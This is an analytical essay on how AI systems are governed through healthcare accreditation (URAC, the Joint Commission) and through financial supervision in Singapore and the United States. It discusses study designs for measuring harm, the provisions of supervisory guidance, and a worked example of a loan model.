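URAC removes the applicant's name before an independent board decides on accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. This should prevent the board from favouring a famous hospital. Anonymity does not remove industry influence over the criteria, since URAC's advisory committee included people from Pfizer, the insurers' association AHIP and the AI company Aidoc, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why URAC Sees Urgency in Creating an AI Accreditation in Healthcare* (2025).

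None of the first three recipients of URAC's health care AI accreditation was a hospital. One of them, the consultancy RediMinds, introduced formal rules on unapproved AI tools during its review and restricted what staff could enter into public chatbots (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). This is a small piece of evidence that a review can change what an organisation does, although it comes from an announcement of the award.

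URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that the organization had seen no need for an AI accreditation while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force. It changed its mind after President Trump rescinded the order.

The ACR's scheme covers a narrower field, so specific tests could be easier to set. For instance, radiologists could require every facility to run its software on the same set of difficult scans. A hospital may not want to pay for all three schemes, so the accreditors should accept one another's findings where their criteria overlap.

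### Data that would show less harm

Comparing certified hospitals with others won't be enough to show that certification reduces harm. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that Hackensack Meridian had been refining its AI governance for years before the review. If its patients do better than average, certification may explain little of the difference.

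Counts of reported errors could also mislead. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, expanded its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Suppose a certified hospital has 40 AI errors in a year and reports 30 of them, while an uncertified one has 100 and reports 10. The certified hospital would appear three times as dangerous even though it is safer. These reports are better for discovering new kinds of error than for comparing hospitals.

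The Joint Commission could get a fairer comparison by choosing at random which applicants to review first and which to review a year later. Both groups would then be hospitals that wanted the certificate. Researchers would compare outcomes such as missed sepsis cases, delayed treatment and false alarms, separately for each group of patients. They would need to start measuring when hospitals apply, because most of the improvement may come while a hospital prepares for its review.

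Such a study would have to be large. Suppose a sepsis model misses 20% of cases, and certification would reduce that to 17%. Researchers would need about 2,600 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results, which raises the number needed. With 50 sepsis patients per hospital and a modest correlation of 0.02 between their results, each group would need about 5,200 patients from 104 hospitals. The Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 organisations and programmes, so it could eventually recruit enough hospitals, but only if it asks applicants to share their data before most have been certified.

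## Banking and insurance: guidance backed by supervision

Guidance from a bank's supervisor can have much the same effect as a rule, even without statutory force, because the supervisor licenses the bank and repeatedly inspects its records. A hospital has less reason to follow the Joint Commission's AI guidance, and can ignore it and carry on much as before.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issues guidelines that firms can breach without committing a crime or paying a civil penalty. But how well a firm observes them may affect MAS's assessment of its risk, according to MAS's wording on the website AML-CFT. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* adds that MAS may require extra measures from a firm whose observance it finds unsatisfactory. For example, if a bank had never tested its credit model for bias, MAS could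 ask why, treat the bank as riskier and tell it to run the tests.

### What a study of twenty jurisdictions found

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the European Union. By the end of July 2026, they had found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in 101 documents. These provisions covered assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting some uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

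The researchers classified recommendations partly by who had issued them. They coded a statement that firms "should" do something as enforceable soft law if the issuing body had enforcement powers, and as non-enforceable if it did not.

Five of the documents, containing 21 provisions, concerned financial services. None created a statutory duty, but 15 of the provisions were coded as enforceable soft law. These came from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel. India's document contributed none because it was an advisory committee's report, not an instruction from the supervisor. Financial services accounted for about 5% of all the provisions in the study but 27% of the enforceable soft law.

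The researchers recorded the issuers' powers, but not whether firms complied or supervisors followed up, so this finding doesn't show that banks obey guidance more than other firms do. A recommendation from a financial supervisor could count as enforceable even if every bank ignored it. Under South Korea's voluntary guidelines, for instance, financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that could threaten the financial system, but the guidelines set no consequence for failing to report.

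Five documents are also a small sample. The researchers did not choose the jurisdictions at random, so 15 out of 21 is not an estimate for financial regulation in general. They usually made one record for each section of a document, so guidance with more sections counts for more. The study excluded the United States and China, and none of the five documents was from Singapore.

Schwab and colleagues think the guidance gets its force from the existing relationship between supervisor and firm. The five documents rest on different bodies of law, such as money-laundering rules in Israel and consumer protection in the Emirates, so a common legal basis can't explain that force. Their account is plausible and fits what MAS says about its own guidelines. Testing it would require comparing how firms behave under similar guidance with and without a supervisor behind it.

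### Singapore: principles, a toolkit, then guidelines

MAS took eight years to move from general principles to supervisory guidelines on AI, and firms helped write much of the technical detail. In 2018 it published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which it had developed with a committee of senior industry figures, as Fintech News Singapore reported. Under the first fairness principle, reproduced in ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify those decisions. Firms should also be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs.

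A bank could accept both principles and still not know how to test a credit model, so MAS led a consortium called Veritas, which included banks, insurers and technology firms such as Amazon and Google. The consortium started with credit risk scoring and customer marketing, according to Central Banking's *MAS completes first phase of AI ethics initiative*, and published its fairness method in January 2021. A year later it released methods for all four principles, a checklist and open-source software. It released version 2.0 of the toolkit in June 2023, when it had 31 members, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023).

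The fairness method helps a bank define its own fairness objectives for a system, identify the relevant personal attributes and look for unintentional bias. As with hiring tools, the result can depend on which measure of fairness the bank chooses, so MAS would need to examine that choice as well.

In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed how major banks were using AI. It drew on that review for the draft guidelines it published in November 2025, and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risks (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026). A bank also remains accountable for AI that another company develops or runs for it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party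 AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

None of this applies yet. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on firms' capabilities take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft proposed only a 12-month transition. The later date for life-cycle controls may affect borrowers most, because those controls probably include tests of credit models. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for AI agents.

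Meanwhile, the industry has continued to write practical advice. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two handbooks from March 2026. MAS released one with contributions from banks, insurers and capital market firms, and the Association of Banks in Singapore released the other, on generative AI. Both came out before MAS had finalised its guidelines, so firms should check the advice against the final text.

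### American banks: a framework from the industry

In the United States, the industry did more of the writing and the supervisors' role is less definite. The Cyber Risk Institute helped produce the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. Captain Compliance's *U.S. Treasury Steps In to Help Financial Sector Navigate AI Adoption* describes the institute as a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework adapts the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI framework to finance.

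A firm first completes a questionnaire that places it at a stage of AI adoption, from "initial" to "embedded". The questions cover matters such as the business impact of its AI, its use of other companies' systems and the sensitivity of its data. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the framework has 230 control objectives, sorted by stage. A credit union that only uses a chatbot to draft letters would need fewer controls than a bank whose models approve loans.

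FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* points out a problem with this order. A firm can't complete the questionnaire accurately without a list of its AI systems, but making that list is one of the control objectives. A bank that overlooked a loan model could place itself at too early a stage and skip the controls the model needed. An examiner should therefore check how the bank determined its stage before looking at its controls.

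The Treasury released the framework with a glossary of AI terms. Its announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, credits the work to a joint effort by government and industry bodies and presents the framework as a practical resource. The announcement does not require firms to adopt the framework or bank examiners to use it, though the Treasury promises to keep working with federal and state regulators. The same public-private group has also produced material on explaining AI decisions, assessing data quality and dealing with AI-enabled fraud.

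Lowenstein Sandler expects many of the controls to produce evidence that can withstand supervisory review, and says state regulators look to guidance like this for emerging best practice. If examiners start asking about the control objectives, the framework could become as hard to ignore as MAS's guidelines. Otherwise, it is a detailed industry code that a bank can choose not to use.

### Insurers: existing duties and the examiner's list

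American insurers know more about what their supervisors will ask. State officials supervise them, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) brings those officials together. In its model bulletin on AI, which each state can issue under its own name, NAIC (2023) begins with existing laws, including bans on unfair trade practices and unfair handling of claims. Property and casualty insurance rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, whether a person or a model sets them.

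The bulletin takes a management-based approach, in which each insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems, with controls that reflect the possible harm to consumers. The programme may rely on an outside standard such as NIST's framework. The bulletin encourages insurers to test for errors and bias, but lets them choose their own thresholds. The word "bias" was itself debated just before the vote, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*, but it appears several times in the adopted text.

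The final part lists what an examiner may request. An insurer may have to provide its written programme, evidence that it adopted the programme, details of any AI systems excluded from it, and the thresholds it used to validate its models. Even an insurer without a written programme can expect questions about its models and their outcomes. Insurers can use the list to decide which records to keep now for a later inspection.

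Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* counted 24 states that had adopted the bulletin by May 2025. Others have adopted it since, including Mississippi, which issued its version on 22 July 2026.

The NAIC has also been developing a standard set of questions for examiners. The draft's four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, its high-risk systems and the data behind its models, as Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* explains. Twelve states joined a pilot planned for March to September 2026. They have used the questions in general inquiries and in inspections of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, according to NAIC (2026).

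Life insurers' trade association objected that the draft was better suited to finding harm to consumers than to judging a company's finances, and asked for a separate tool for financial examinations in NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*. The request is reasonable because a pricing model can be profitable and still treat some customers unfairly. Monitaur's *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot* reported that a vote on the revised version was due in November 2026. State regulators do not have to use the tool.

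### One loan model, from statute to examiner

Suppose an American bank uses a model to decide on small-business loans. The model approves 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, although sex is not one of its inputs.

| Step | What applies | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in credit | The bank is responsible for the model's decisions |
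| Regulation | Regulation B has not covered disparate impact since July 2026 | The gap in approval rates does not by itself breach the regulation |
| Guidance | The industry framework calls for an inventory of AI systems and controls suited to the bank's stage | The bank should have records of the model and its checks |
| Examiner's question (illustrative) | "Did you choose any input as a substitute for sex?" | The bank needs evidence of why it chose each input |

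An examiner could also ask why the model approves fewer women, but the bank could admit that it had never looked for a fairer model and face no penalty under the regulation. The bank may still want to keep its records in case a court reads the statute more broadly.

In Singapore, the same gap might breach MAS's first fairness principle. MAS could ask the bank to justify a model that disadvantages women and, if its justification was poor, require further measures. It could not fine the bank merely for breaching the principle.

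American insurers are in a clearer position than American lenders. If a car insurer used a model that set higher prices for one group, an examiner could ask for the insurer's bias analysis and thresholds, then check the prices against the state's law on unfairly discriminatory rates. Good records and regular inspections do little for borrowers or policyholders unless the supervisor is both required and willing to enforce the law.

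### What supervision adds and whom it misses

Supervisors can get far more information than most outsiders. An insurance examiner can ask for the test results behind a model, whereas New York City's consumer agency checked the hiring audits that companies had posted. To extend this access to suppliers, the NAIC bulletin suggests that insurers seek contracts that let them audit a supplier or receive its audit reports, and that require the supplier to cooperate with regulators.

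Repeated contact also suits software that changes often. A supervisor can ask for a missing test this year and check next year whether the bank ran it on the new version. If the bank has not, the supervisor can increase the pressure in stages, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, without first proving an offence in court.

The same influence lets a supervisor make something close to a rule without a vote in the legislature. MAS did consult on its draft for eleven weeks and reported "strong support" for its approach. But banks have more time and money than borrowers to answer a technical consultation. A bank that thinks its supervisor has gone too far may comply anyway because it needs the supervisor's goodwill on other matters, and then no court rules on the question.

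One expert, whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed about Chile, thought sector regulators could keep pace with AI better than a legislature, but accepted that this carries a democratic deficit. The expert cited a recommendation from the national consumer agency. Companies resisted it at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The NAIC bulletin reduces the democratic deficit by tying its expectations to statutes that legislatures have passed, but does not remove it, because the regulators themselves added the expectation of a written AI programme.

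Supervisors can also treat firms unevenly. MAS lets firms tailor their approach to their risks, which spares a small insurer from building the same controls as a multinational bank. But different inspectors may then make different demands of two similar banks, and neither bank can easily find out. In American insurance, examiners' questions may vary by state. Publishing the list of questions, as the NAIC has done, helps firms compare their treatment. Supervisors could also publish anonymous summaries of what they found and what they made firms change, so that customers could see whether the guidance had any effect.

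A company that supplies a credit model may hold no financial licence and so fall outside supervision, and a small bank may be unable to make a large supplier open its records. The NAIC bulletin therefore recommends audit rights only "where appropriate and available". Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions in sector-specific documents that called for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none was enforceable. The enforceable provisions in those documents all applied to systems already in use at a supervised organisation.

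Other sectors can't get the same results just by copying the documents. A warehouse company doesn't need a licence to recruit staff, and no inspector examines its screening tool each year. If an employment regulator issued MAS's guidelines under its own name, employers could treat them as advice unless the legislature also gave the regulator power to inspect the tools and demand changes.
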